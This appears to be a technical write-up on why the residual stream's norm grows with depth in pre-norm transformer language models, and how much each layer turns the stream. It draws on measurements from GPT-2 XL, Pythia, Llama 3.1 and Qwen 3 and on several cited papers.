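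Extreme norms also affect measurements of how far each layer turns the stream. For every token in their Pythia-410m sample, Liu and colleagues recorded the angle between the stream before and after each of the 24 layers. The tokens fell into two clusters. In the larger one, each middle layer turned the stream by about 0.45 radians (26 degrees). The other cluster, with about 0.4 percent of tokens, resembled a pattern in which the stream stops turning after the first seven layers and turns again only at the last. The tokens they checked from this cluster were the first tokens of documents.

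Liu and colleagues compare this to what we would expect if simple inputs needed fewer layers. Massive activations are a simpler explanation. A perpendicular write that turns an ordinary stream by 26 degrees would turn a stream 50 times as long by about half a degree. The layers may therefore still be writing to these tokens while hardly changing the stream's direction.

First tokens probably don't fill the whole cluster. The cluster holds 0.4 percent of two million tokens, or about 8,000, but the sample had only 4,800 documents and so at most 4,800 first tokens. The others may be delimiters, though Liu and colleagues don't report what they are. Excluding only position 0 may therefore leave some extreme tokens in, and in Mistral-7B without a beginning-of-sequence token it would remove the wrong one. A safer method is to compare the norms of all tokens at a middle layer and exclude those far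 from the rest.

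## Why the norm grows

A massive activation gets most of its norm from one or two sublayers, but an ordinary token's norm builds up over many sublayer writes. How much each write adds depends on its length relative to the stream and on the angle between them.

### What a single addition does

Call the stream x and the write w. Let r = ‖w‖/‖x‖ be the relative update size and φ the angle between the two vectors. The squared norm of the sum is

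‖x + w‖² = ‖x‖² + 2‖x‖‖w‖ cos φ + ‖w‖²

and dividing by ‖x‖² gives the square of the growth factor g:

g² = 1 + 2r cos φ + r²

If a write is at right angles to the stream, cos φ = 0 and g = √(1 + r²). If it points in the same direction as the stream, cos φ = 1 and g = 1 + r. The difference is large for small writes. With r = 0.1, an aligned write lengthens the stream by 10 percent, and one at right angles lengthens it by only 0.5 percent.

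The norm falls exactly when cos φ is below −r/2, where φ is the angle between the write and the stream, and r is the write's norm divided by the stream's. For r = 0.3, the angle must exceed about 99 degrees, so a write at 95 degrees still lengthens the stream even though it points slightly against it.

Random directions in a space of d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines that typically differ from zero by about 1/√d. In GPT-2 XL, where d = 1,600, that is 0.025. A random write with r = 0.3 would shorten the stream only if its cosine with the stream were below −0.15, which is six standard deviations from the average. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* uses this geometry to argue that the norm rises unless the writes systematically point against the stream. Even a small systematic tendency to do so is enough to stop the growth, so *Beam Model Technical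 Report* (2026), which describes a pre-norm model with extra normalization, overstates the case when it calls the increase with depth inevitable. If every write had length 1 and a cosine of −0.1 with the stream, a growing norm would level off at 5, where r = 0.2 and cos φ = −r/2.

### Why equal writes are not enough

If the embedding has length 1 and every layer writes a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, each layer adds 1 to the squared norm. The norm after l layers is then √(1 + l), which is 7 after 48 layers. If these writes all point along the stream instead, the norm is 1 + l, or 49. If the cosine between each write and the stream is fixed at a value between 0 and 1, the norm also grows linearly in later layers, but with a smaller slope. At a cosine of 0.2, each layer eventually adds about 0.2 to the norm.

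Equal writes describe a model well before training. Csordás and colleagues point out that normalization gives every sublayer an input of the same length, so with random initial weights all sublayers have the same expected output norm. In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) derived formulas for how the variance of the stream's coordinates changes through an entire transformer at initialization. In a pre-norm model, the variance rises linearly with depth, so the norm rises as the square root of depth, as it does when equal writes are at right angles to each other. The formulas stayed within 10 percent of the measured values for models with up to 768 layers.

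Kedia and colleagues found that the variance of the residual stream still rose about linearly with depth in a 48-layer pre-norm model of width 1,024 after 100,000 training steps. They also report that sublayer outputs always had a positive covariance with the stream in their experiments. This covariance must have had little effect in the 48-layer model, since consistently aligned outputs would make the variance rise with the square of depth. GPT-2 XL also has 48 layers, so depth alone does not explain its exponential growth.

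The table compares GPT-2 XL with the two kinds of equal writes, over the stretch where its growth factor is steady.

| Writes | Factor at the 6th layer | Factor at the 41st layer | Total growth, layers 5 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length, right angles | 1.080 | 1.012 | 2.6 |
| Equal length, aligned | 1.167 | 1.024 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, measured | 1.045 | 1.045 | 4.9 |

The measured total lies between the other two, so writes of equal length at some intermediate angle could produce it. But their growth factor would fall steadily with depth, because a write of fixed length increases the norm of a longer stream by a smaller factor. The constant growth factor, rather than the total growth, is therefore the evidence that later layers make longer writes.

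For a steady factor of 1.045, the addition formula requires

r = √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30 for writes at right angles

r = 1.045 − 1 = 0.045 for aligned writes

In either case, r has to stay the same while the stream becomes 4.9 times as long, so a layer's total write must also become 4.9 times as long between layers 5 and 41. The stream's norm grows exponentially when every layer's write has the same length relative to the stream it is added to.

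Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* why later layers might write longer vectors. They calculate that the sum of L independent random vectors of length 1 has an expected squared norm of L, so a further layer must write a vector of length about √L to overwrite it. If every layer wrote a vector orthogonal to the stream and equal to it in length, the norm would grow by a factor of √2 per layer and reach 4,096 times its initial value after 24 layers. Measured growth is far slower, so layers evidently write vectors with only a fraction of the length needed to overwrite the stream.

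The first design tried in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* multiplied each layer's output by the norm of the residual stream, so the outputs automatically scaled with the stream. Early in training, the outputs pointed largely along the stream, so every layer multiplied the stream's norm by a factor above 1. These factors compounded into exponential growth, and training was highly unstable. A plain pre-norm model has no such multiplier. Each sublayer's output depends on the normalized stream, so any increase in the output's length has to come from the weights or from some property of the stream other than its norm.

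One theorem seems to predict exponential growth for plain pre-norm models as well. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, in a pre-norm model trained with weight decay, the mean absolute value of the final stream is at most

(1 + C)ᴰ · ‖X₀‖ / √(nd)

where X₀ contains the embeddings of all n tokens, D is the number of blocks, and C depends on the strength of the decay. The proof uses a simplified model whose blocks consist of a single attention head. This is an upper limit, and it can be far above the actual norm. Because a sublayer's input has a fixed length, its weights and gain also set a maximum length for its write, however long the stream is. If B is the largest such maximum in the model, the norm after D blocks is at most ‖h₀‖ + D·B for each token, which is only linear in D. Exponential growth can continue indefinitely only if the weights or gains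 increase with depth. The paper itself notes that exponential growth is a particular risk when weight decay is too weak to keep the weight matrices small.

### Tests on GPT-2 XL

In 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL, MLP outputs lengthened by about 4.5 percent per layer. Attention outputs grew at the same rate until about layer 30, then fell behind. The researchers considered two explanations for this growth. One is that later layers have larger weights, and so would produce longer outputs for any input. The other is that some property of the stream that normalization does not remove, such as the number of features it contains, makes the outputs longer.

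A small example shows how the second explanation could work. The vectors x = ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and y = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1) both have norm 1, so RMSNorm scales them by the same factor. Suppose one neuron detects alternating signs, with input weights 100 · (−1, 1, −1, 1), and another detects a difference between the first and third coordinates, with input weights 100 · (−1, 0, 1, 0). For x, the neurons receive inputs of 200 and 0. For y, both receive 100. A sigmoid function, which maps 0 to 0.5 and large positive numbers to almost 1, turns these into about (1, 0.5) for x and (1, 1) for y. The output for y is 26 percent longer because y strongly activates both neurons.

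To separate the explanations, the researchers looked for growth that does not depend on the stream. In each attention head, the value matrix transforms what the head reads, and the output matrix turns the result into what the head adds to the stream. The researchers multiplied these two matrices and computed the product's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm measures how long the output typically is for random inputs of a standard size. Across the 25 heads in each layer, it increased with depth at roughly the same rate as the measured attention output. The output bias was small until the last few layers.

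This supports the first explanation, but the absolute lengths don't match. When the researchers put a random vector through the value and output matrices of all 25 heads and added the results, the sum was five times as long as the real attention output. They suggest that real heads may attend mostly to the start token, which may lead them to add only a short vector to the stream, or that random vectors don't represent the stream well. Averaging over positions could also contribute, because the mean of 25 perpendicular vectors of equal length is a fifth as long as each vector.

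For the MLPs, they used random vectors with mean 0 and variance 1 as inputs at every layer. From layer 30 to layer 43, the norm of the outputs grew at the same rate as that of the real MLP outputs. Since the inputs had the same distribution at every layer, the MLP weights must cause this growth. A lack of growth would have been only weak evidence against this explanation, because the MLPs could respond quite differently to random vectors than to real ones. The random inputs did activate about four times as many neurons as real inputs and produced outputs with much larger norms.

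The researchers then looked for the weights responsible. The norms of the MLP's weight matrices grew with depth, but much more slowly than 4.5 percent per layer, and the norms of its biases did not come close to that rate either. The share of active neurons, meaning those with a positive input to their activation function, did increase at about the expected rate. It also increased for random inputs, so it is a property of the weights, though one that can't be seen from their norms alone.

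However, the share of active neurons cannot be the full explanation, because it grew exponentially only from layer 5 to about layer 20, while the outputs for random inputs grew exponentially from layer 30 to layer 43. The effect on length may also be too small. If the active neurons write perpendicular vectors of equal length, having 4.5 percent more of them lengthens the sum by only about 2.2 percent. A larger increase would require the vectors to be partly aligned.

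Finally, the researchers predicted the norm's growth from the measured lengths of the writes, treating them as uncorrelated with the stream and therefore perpendicular to it. The predicted growth was far too small, so the writes in GPT-2 XL must point partly along the stream. Such writes can be shorter and still produce the same growth. For example, a growth factor of 1.045 requires r of about 0.16 at a cosine of 0.2, compared with 0.30 if the write is perpendicular.

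### Gains and weight decay

If later layers need larger weights, weight decay should work against them. Csordás and colleagues and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* both argue that decay discourages later layers from increasing their outputs in step with the stream's norm. The norm can still grow exponentially under decay. Meta trained its OPT models with a decay of 0.1, and their norm curves have long straight stretches on a log scale. EleutherAI used the same value for GPT-Neo and 0.01 for Pythia, and both families have less regular curves. The strength of the decay evidently does not determine the curve's shape by itself.

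Training can avoid the weight decay penalty by increasing the gains of the normalization layers, which many training programs exempt from decay. Even if decay applied to them, a larger gain would add less to the penalty than a larger matrix. In GPT-2 XL, doubling the gain before the MLP has the same effect on the neurons' inputs as doubling every entry of the MLP's input matrix, but the gain has 1,600 entries and the matrix has 10.24 million.

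Franke and colleagues propose this explanation for the norm growth in their baseline, a pre-norm model with half a billion parameters and a weight decay of 0.1. They reason that the gains "likely" produce the longer outputs, since decay restrains the weights. As evidence, they plot gain norms and stream norms by layer after training, and they call the growth in the gains "slightly correlated." Their modified model has a much flatter norm curve, but it also limits the weights, replaces the normalization layers and changes how each output is combined with the stream. Comparing the two models therefore can't show how much of the baseline's growth comes from the gains.

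A small increase in the gains can lengthen an MLP's output more than proportionally. In an MLP like the one in the baseline, the output is a product of two factors that both depend on the gain. Where the activation function is nearly linear, doubling the gain therefore makes the output four times as long, and multiplying the gain by 2.2 makes it about five times as long.

The GPT-2 XL tests do not separate gains from matrices because the software multiplies each gain into the next weight matrix before the analysis. Part or all of the increase in the attention weights may therefore come from the gains. The researchers noticed a puzzle. If training penalizes large matrices but not large gains, it should shrink the matrices almost to nothing and increase the gains to compensate.

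*Learnable Multipliers* (2026) offers a reason to expect weight matrices at different depths to have similar norms, with differences in scale between layers appearing in the normalization gains. Gradient noise increases a matrix's norm while weight decay reduces it, and the two balance at a norm proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The training settings therefore determine the norm, even if a different one would suit the layer better. Each entry of a gain scales one column of the next matrix and collects the gradient of that whole column. This averages out much of the noise, so the gain can settle at a useful value.

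The gains increase with depth in many models. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 trained language models from nine families and found this pattern in all of them, more clearly in the gains before the MLP than in those before attention. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99 percent of the gain vector's coordinates follow the same nearly steady upward path, so most of the change amounts to one multiplier per layer. The remaining coordinates change the vector's direction. Srivastava and Kanan interpret the vector's size and direction together as a learned code for the layer's position.

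A single multiplier that rises with depth would also fit the simpler idea that later layers need larger outputs. This could explain why the pattern is weaker before attention, where the gain also scales the queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine where a head attends. Doubling the gain would multiply these dot products by four and could make the attention weights much more extreme.

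Larger gains may also be a response to growth that has already happened. As the norm grows, a feature of fixed length becomes smaller after normalization, and a larger gain restores its size. The same gain would also tend to lengthen the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, so larger gains and norm growth may each cause the other. Settling this would require training models with the gains fixed at the same value in all layers and measuring how much of the norm growth remains.

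Srivastava and Kanan trained models with a related modification, which multiplies the input and the output of every sublayer by separate factors. Each factor is a smooth function of depth with a few learned parameters, so training could set the length of the writes directly. Training reduced the inputs and amplified the outputs. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the stream was 4 to 100 times that of the unmodified model, so its norm was 2 to 10 times as large. But the factors also change how easily the rest of the network learns, so the result doesn't identify the benefit of a large norm.

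### Outweighing instead of erasing

The measurements show that later layers of GPT-2 XL write longer vectors, and that much of the increase comes from their weights. Why training produces such weights is still conjecture. In 2023, the researchers favoured the explanation that a transformer cannot easily erase old content from the stream, so it makes new content larger until it outweighs the old. This argument has four premises.

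1. The model predicts better if content that later layers no longer need becomes weaker.
2. Erasing that content is difficult, because the normalized input hides how long the cancelling write must be.
3. Outweighing it is easier, because a longer write reduces the relative size of everything already in the stream, whatever the stream's norm.
4. This advantage is worth the cost of larger weights.

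The first premise is plausible for a stream with limited capacity, and the researchers suggested in discussion that information needed only by nearby layers could fade this way without being actively removed. But outweighing weakens useful content as much as useless content, so some layers would have to amplify any information the model needs much later. The tests on GPT-2 XL did not measure whether fading improves predictions.

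The second premise is only partly true. Suppose an unwanted component is 0.1 times the stream's norm, so its length is 10 when the norm is 100 and 11 when the norm is 110. A sublayer adapted to a norm of 100 writes a cancelling vector of length 10 in both cases, which removes the whole component at a norm of 100 and 91 percent of it at 110. A second sublayer adapted in the same way would then leave less than 1 percent. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* likewise notes that a layer can match the stream's norm only on average, and so writes too little for some tokens and too much for others. This problem is worse when the norm varies more between tokens at a given layer, so approximate erasing should work well where ordinary tokens have similar norms.

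The researchers had expected norms to grow throughout, and were surprised that they fell in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models. They suggest that these models can predict the normalization scale well enough to cancel part of the stream. A reader of their results pointed out that the norms fall only in the last two layers. He suspected that the conversion of the stream into logits causes this, because the Pythia models use a different tokenizer from OPT and GPT-2. That difference cannot explain the falls in GPT-Neo, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer. If the cause is confined to the last layers, the falls are not evidence against the hypothesis for the middle layers, but they still show that cancellation is possible despite normalization.

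Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write vectors with a negative cosine to the residual stream, which they interpret as erasing. The stream's norm still grows rapidly, which is possible because a vector with a slightly negative cosine need not shorten the stream. Erasing and growth can therefore occur together. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation is uncertain when many features overlap in superposition, so the result weakens the second premise without refuting it.

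The angle of the writes in GPT-2 XL is a further problem for the hypothesis. New content outweighs old content most effectively when it is at right angles to the stream, because any part of a write that points along the stream also lengthens the old content. For example, if the cosine between write and stream is 0.2 and the norm grows by 4.5 percent per layer, the aligned part of the write lengthens the old content by 3.3 percent, so its relative size falls by only 1.2 percent per layer. With right-angled writes it would fall by 4.3 percent. Over 36 layers, old content would keep about 65 percent of its relative size with the partly aligned writes and 20 percent with right-angled ones.

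This calculation assumes that the aligned part strengthens all old content equally. It could instead strengthen a single large component, such as one that all tokens share, and everything else in the stream would then fade faster. The norm curve is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require measuring how the relative size of particular features changes with depth.

### Gradients as a rival explanation

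Two readers of the 2023 results proposed that the growth is a side effect of how gradients pass through a deep network. One argued that exponential change is natural in any system that applies many steps. Small differences in the input tend to grow or shrink by a similar factor at each step, and so do gradients, which measure the same sensitivity. The researchers replied that pre-norm models avoid this problem because residual connections link every layer directly to the output. The reader agreed that pre-norm models avoid vanishing gradients and that differences between inputs can grow exponentially without the norm doing so, but he still expected some connection.

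The results of Kedia and colleagues support the reply. In a post-norm model at initialization, the variance of the gradients changes exponentially with depth. In a pre-norm model, it is largest at the first layers and falls roughly as one over the layer number. They found the same decline in a 64-layer model with 30 billion parameters after 150,000 training steps. A pre-norm model that follows this theory has no exponential gradient pattern that could appear in its norms. In the theory, the norm also influences the gradient, through the same division that damps gradients at attention sinks.

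The second reader started from theoretical work on very wide networks, where, roughly, training changes mainly the last layer. If each layer learns less than the one after it, the weights could end up larger towards the end of the model. He offered a small simulation but withdrew it when the result turned out not to be exponential. The idea also fits poorly with pre-norm models, whose gradients are larger at early layers. Language models also usually train with Adam or a variant, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so layers with larger gradients do not necessarily change more.

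According to McClendon and colleagues, the magnitude of the stream has almost no harmful effect on a pre-norm model's predictions, but it does matter for the gradients in the backward pass. If a large norm does little harm to predictions, some of the growth may occur simply because training does little to prevent it. However, their experiments concern massive activations, and they did not test whether the same reasoning explains growth at ordinary tokens. This reasoning also doesn't explain why the longer writes are in the later layers.

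Another reader suggested a change to the architecture that would help to test the outweighing hypothesis. The model would divide the stream by 1.045 before adding each write:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ/1.045 + fₗ(Norm(hₗ))

where fₗ is the output of the whole layer. Old content would then fade by 4.3 percent per layer without any increase in the writes, and if the writes were at right angles to the stream and equally long, the norm would settle at about 3.4 times their length. If later layers write longer vectors because fading improves predictions, training this model should produce writes of similar length at all depths. If the writes still became longer towards the end, the growth would need another explanation.

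## How much each layer changes the stream

Normalization discards the stream's length, so a layer affects the next one mainly by changing the stream's direction. The growth factor does not measure this change, because a short write in the stream's direction can lengthen it as much as a longer perpendicular write, but only the perpendicular write changes the direction.

### Size, cosine and turning angle

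Three measures describe how a write changes the stream: its relative update size r, the cosine of its angle φ with the stream, and the turning angle θ between the stream before and after the write.

The turning angle follows from the other two measures. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each write into a part parallel to the stream x and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part has length r‖x‖ cos φ, with a minus sign if it points backwards, and the perpendicular part has length r‖x‖ sin φ. After the addition, the stream extends ‖x‖(1 + r cos φ) along its old direction and r‖x‖ sin φ at right angles to it. The tangent of the turning angle is the ratio of these two lengths, in which ‖x‖ cancels:

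tan θ = r sin φ / (1 + r cos φ)

This holds as long as 1 + r cos φ is positive. If it is negative, the write has reversed the stream's component along the old direction, and θ is more than 90 degrees.

The table applies the formula to four writes that all lengthen the stream by 4.5 percent, the steady rate in GPT-2 XL.

| Cosine between write and stream | Relative update size | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|
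| 1 | 0.045 | 0° |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 9° |
| 0 | 0.30 | 17° |
| −0.2 | 0.56 | 32° |

Two models could therefore have identical norm curves while the layers of one turn the stream several times as far as those of the other. The growth factor g and the turning angle together do determine the write's size and cosine:

r² = 1 + g² − 2g cos θ

cos φ = (g cos θ − 1)/r

If a write is r times as long as the stream, with r < 1, it can turn the stream by at most arcsin r. It reaches this limit when it points slightly against the stream. For r = 0.1, the limit is about 5.7 degrees.

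### What the next sublayer reads

Suppose the residual stream has norm 10. If a sublayer adds a vector of length 10 in the stream's direction, the norm doubles but the next sublayer's normalized input stays the same. Adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to the stream raises the norm only to 10.2, but it turns the stream by 11 degrees and moves the normalized vector by about 20 percent of its length.

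For small changes, *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the general rule as the derivative of RMSNorm without gain:

J = (√d/‖x‖) · (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The bracket removes whatever part of the change lies along x, and the factor in front shrinks the rest in proportion to the stream's length. LayerNorm does the same to the stream after subtracting its mean. The learned gain then gives the coordinates different weights, so two writes that turn the stream by the same angle can still affect the next sublayer differently, for example if one lies mostly in coordinates where the gain is close to zero.

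A write along the stream still matters further on, because it changes the relative size of everything that later layers add.

He et al. multiplied either the parallel or the perpendicular part of the writes by a constant in all layers of Qwen3-1.7B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points for attention writes and by millions for MLP writes. Changing the parallel part raised perplexity far less, but for MLP writes it still rose quickly once the constant was below 0 or above 1. The change in the stream's length may be responsible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

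The comparison is also uneven because the perpendicular part is usually much longer. In the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, removing the parallel part changed attention writes by about 25 percent of their length, so the perpendicular part was about 97 percent as long as the full write. But the size of an edit does not fully determine the damage. He and colleagues also edited what attention gathers from other tokens before it passes through the output matrix. This edit changed attention writes by 49 percent of their length but harmed the model less than removing the parallel part from the finished write.

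### Equal writes and growing writes

Whether norm growth reduces the turning angle depends on how the length of the writes changes with depth. If the embedding and all writes have length 1 and each write is at right angles to the stream, the stream that enters layer l has norm √l, so

r = 1/√l and θ = arctan(1/√l)

The turning angle falls from 45 degrees at layer 1 to 18 degrees at layer 10, 12 degrees at layer 24 and 8 degrees at layer 48. In this model, later layers change the stream less because its norm grows.

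If the norm of the writes grows in proportion to the norm of the stream, their ratio r stays constant. Each layer then turns the stream by the same angle, provided that the angle between write and stream doesn't change. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate, perpendicular writes would turn the stream by 17 degrees at both layer 5 and layer 41, although the stream's norm is 4.9 times as large at layer 41. If the cosine between write and stream were 0.2, the stream would turn by 9 degrees at both layers.

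Norm growth alone is therefore no evidence that late layers contribute less. The norm grows faster when the size of each layer's write stays proportional to the stream's norm than when it shrinks relative to that norm. Determining which happens in a given model requires measuring the writes.

### Measurements in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3

Csordás and colleagues measured the relative update size and the cosine in Llama 3.1 70B on their 10 GSM8K examples. For a whole layer, they divided the norm of aₗ + mₗ by the norm of hₗ. For the MLP alone, they divided the norm of mₗ by the norm of the stream after attention had written to it.

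The relative update size was steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Writes in the first half must therefore have grown roughly in proportion to the stream, but those just after the middle did not. In the equal-writes case, r instead declines gradually from the first layer on. The norm grows in both halves, so its growth alone can't explain why the drop comes near the middle. The weights of the later layers, or what those layers compute, must also differ.

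The cosine changed at about the same depth. It was close to zero at the first layer, then mostly positive for a stretch, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle it turned sharply positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing features, a cosine of zero as writing new ones, and a positive cosine as strengthening existing ones. On this reading, the model switches from erasing to strengthening where its updates become relatively small.

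The sign of the cosine affects the stream's norm more than its direction. At r = 0.3, changing the cosine from −0.2 to 0.2 reduces the turning angle only from 17 to 16 degrees, but it raises the growth factor from 0.985 to 1.10, so the update lengthens the stream instead of slightly shortening it. The smaller turns in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B must therefore come mainly from the drop in relative update size.

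Superposition is one limit of the cosine measure. Csordás and colleagues also note that if a layer erases or strengthens some features while writing new ones, the new ones do not show up in the cosine. At a cosine of −0.2, the part of the write perpendicular to the stream is 98 percent as long as the whole write, so a layer that counts as erasing may mainly be adding something new.

Even when features are orthogonal, the cosine combines changes to separate features into one number. If the stream is (4, 3) and a layer writes (2, −2), the layer strengthens the first feature by half and removes two thirds of the second, but the cosine is 0.14, which would count as mild strengthening.

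These limits also apply to measures built on the cosine. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) averages the cosines for attention, MLPs and whole layers, and defines the model's effective depth as the depth where the average turns from negative to positive. It describes these as cosines with the "resulting" stream. If that means the stream after the write is added, the stream already contains the write, which raises the cosine. The cosine with the sum is positive whenever cos φ is above −r, so at r = 0.3 a write with a cosine of −0.2 to the incoming stream would count as strengthening, and the average could turn positive too early.

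The pattern in relative update size is similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, but weaker or absent in Qwen 3. In the 8B and 14B Qwen models, relative update size stays steadier across later layers than in Llama, especially at 14B. In Qwen 3 32B the pattern reverses, and early layers contribute less than late ones. The cosines look broadly alike in all the tested models, so the change from negative to positive cosine does not require a drop in relative update size, even though the two coincide in Llama 3.1 70B.

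### Writes that the next layer partly cancels

All these measures describe one layer at a time, and the next layer may undo part of the change. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared the writes of different layers with each other instead of with the stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the writes of adjacent layers had a cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Writes of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively correlated.

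In a space of 4,096 dimensions, even a cosine of −0.1 is six standard deviations from the mean for two independent random vectors, so −0.2 is far from what chance would produce. Patrawala and colleagues also compared the writes with independent draws from each layer's outputs, to account for layers that favour certain directions. By that standard, a typical case was still about three standard deviations from the mean. The pattern is learned, since it was absent from OLMo 7B after 5 percent of training but present in the middle layers by 21 percent. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's write, the next layer adjusted its correction.

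Adding up the sizes of separate layers' writes therefore overstates the lasting change, though not by much. Two perpendicular writes of length 1 add up to a vector of length 1.41. At a cosine of −0.2 the sum has length 1.26, which is 11 percent shorter than the perpendicular sum, and at −0.4, the lowest value in the study, it is 23 percent shorter.

This cancellation may also explain part of the apparent erasing in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. The incoming stream contains the previous layer's write, so a layer that opposes this write also points slightly against the stream. But if the previous layer's relative update size was 0.3, opposing its write at a cosine of −0.2 lowers the cosine with the whole stream by only about 0.06.

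### Turning angles in trained models

Papers report the turning angle θ on several scales. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (Shibata, Yano and colleagues, 2026) uses a displacement of (1 − cos θ)/2, and *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses an angular distance of θ/π. The table converts between these scales and gives the relative update size a perpendicular write would need to produce each angle.

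| Turning angle | Cosine of the angle | Displacement | Angular distance | r, if perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 26° | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 36° | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no finite value |

A layer can write a sizeable vector to the residual stream while barely changing the stream's direction. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after a layer is always very high, often close to 1. If a layer's write is perpendicular to the incoming stream, a similarity of 0.96 means the write is nearly a third as long as that stream.

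In Pythia-410m, each middle layer turns most tokens by about 0.45 radians (26 degrees), but Liu and colleagues measured turns close to 90 degrees at the first and last layers. The first turn is large because the embedding is short and the first layer can write a vector many times as long.

The middle layers are more informative, because their turning angles can be combined with their growth factors. If each layer wrote a vector perpendicular to the stream, a turn of 0.45 radians would lengthen the stream by 11 percent per layer, or tenfold over the 22 middle layers. But Liu and colleagues report that these layers change the norm only a little. At a growth of 3 percent per layer, for example, the formulas give a relative update size of 0.45 and a cosine of −0.16 between the update and the stream. The middle layers of Pythia-410m therefore probably write partly against the stream, as the layers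 in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B do.

Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle by which a middle layer turns the stream is roughly inversely proportional to the total number of layers. By this rule, each middle layer of a 48-layer model would turn the stream by about 13 degrees, half as much as in the 24-layer model. The rule compares whole models and does not imply that the angle falls from one layer to the next within a model. Deeper models seem to take more and smaller steps, so a small angle in a very deep model is not in itself a sign of weak late layers.

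The size of the last layer's turn is less certain. Shibata and colleagues also found a jump in displacement at or just before the final layer, in Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B. In Pythia 1B, the displacement at the last layer exceeded that of the layer before it by 0.01 a fifth of the way through training and by 0.11 at the end. If the second-to-last layer turned the stream by less than 37 degrees, as most middle layers in their models do, the last layer of the fully trained model turned it by less than 55 degrees, well short of the 90 degrees that Liu and colleagues report for Pythia. The two studies used different texts and some different model sizes, which may explain part of the gap, and the final normalization may also contribute. If the last entry in Liu and colleagues' list of hidden states includes that normalization, its gain, bias and subtraction of the mean would add to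 the measured turn.

Even the smaller jump shows that the stream can change direction a lot when its norm is already large. In many models, the last layer turns the stream further than the middle layers do, even though nearly all the other layers have already written to it. OPT is an exception, since its last layer does not turn the stream by a large angle on average.

Sun and colleagues (2025) found a clearer decline in other models, using averages over 256,000 tokens of web text. In DeepSeek-7B, the angular distance between neighbouring layers falls below 0.2 after layer 18. In Qwen3-8B, it is below 0.2 for nearly half the layers, and in LLaMA2-13B it approaches zero across the last third of the model. Sun and colleagues take these low values as signs that the late layers do little, and connect them with the small effect of removing such layers.

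The LLaMA2-13B result supports this reading best, since turns near zero leave the next sublayer's input almost unchanged. Falling below a threshold of 0.2 is weak evidence, because 0.2 corresponds to 36 degrees, and the middle layers of Pythia-410m, at 0.14, would all fall below it. The 0.2 may also represent a smaller angle, because the same paper's plots of small models rescale the distances to run from 0 to 1, and it is unclear from the text whether the plots of large models do too.

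Sun and colleagues (2025) also trained two 130-million-parameter LLaMA models that differ only in where they normalize. In the pre-norm model, the angular distance falls gradually with depth, much as it does when every layer's write is the same size. In the post-norm model, the early layers change the stream's direction least and the later ones change it more. This is stronger evidence linking the decline to pre-norm than a comparison of published models could provide. But post-norm changes the gradients as well as the length of the stream, so the experiment does not show how much of the decline comes from norm growth.

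## What later heads and MLPs can still read from earlier layers

A write that changes the stream a lot when a layer adds it can be a small part of the stream many layers later. The write keeps its length, but the stream around it grows. The norm of an earlier write divided by the norm of the stream at a later layer is the write's remaining share. If the write's relative update size was r, and the stream has since grown by a factor of g per layer, its remaining share after k layers is

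s = r / gᵏ

Suppose a layer writes a vector of norm 10 into a stream of norm 50, so that the ratio r is 20 percent. At GPT-2 XL's growth factor of 1.045 per layer, the stream's norm reaches about 187 after 30 layers, and the ratio falls to 5.3 percent. It halves about every 16 layers.

Late writes can be small relative to the stream they enter even when early writes are just as large. If the embedding and all writes are equally long and perpendicular to one another, each write is 14 percent as long as the stream after 48 layers. If the writes instead grow in proportion to the stream, the stream grows exponentially, and early writes end up much smaller than late ones.

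### Why a small share can still be readable

An MLP neuron reads the stream along one direction by taking the dot product of the normalized stream with its input weights. If these weights point exactly along the early write, the write contributes 10 to the reading before normalization. The rest of the stream interferes only through its projection onto the same direction. For a random direction, this projection is typically about 1/√d of the stream's length, or 187/40 = 4.7 in GPT-2 XL, so the signal is still about twice the noise.

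Normalization divides both by the same number, so the ratio depends only on the share and the width:

signal / noise ≈ s · √d

A ratio of two allows only a rough reading. If the noise follows a bell curve and the neuron activates whenever the reading exceeds 5, the neuron will be wrong about 14 percent of the time. Just after the layer wrote the vector, the noise was 1.25, and the same threshold would have been wrong about once in 30,000 cases.

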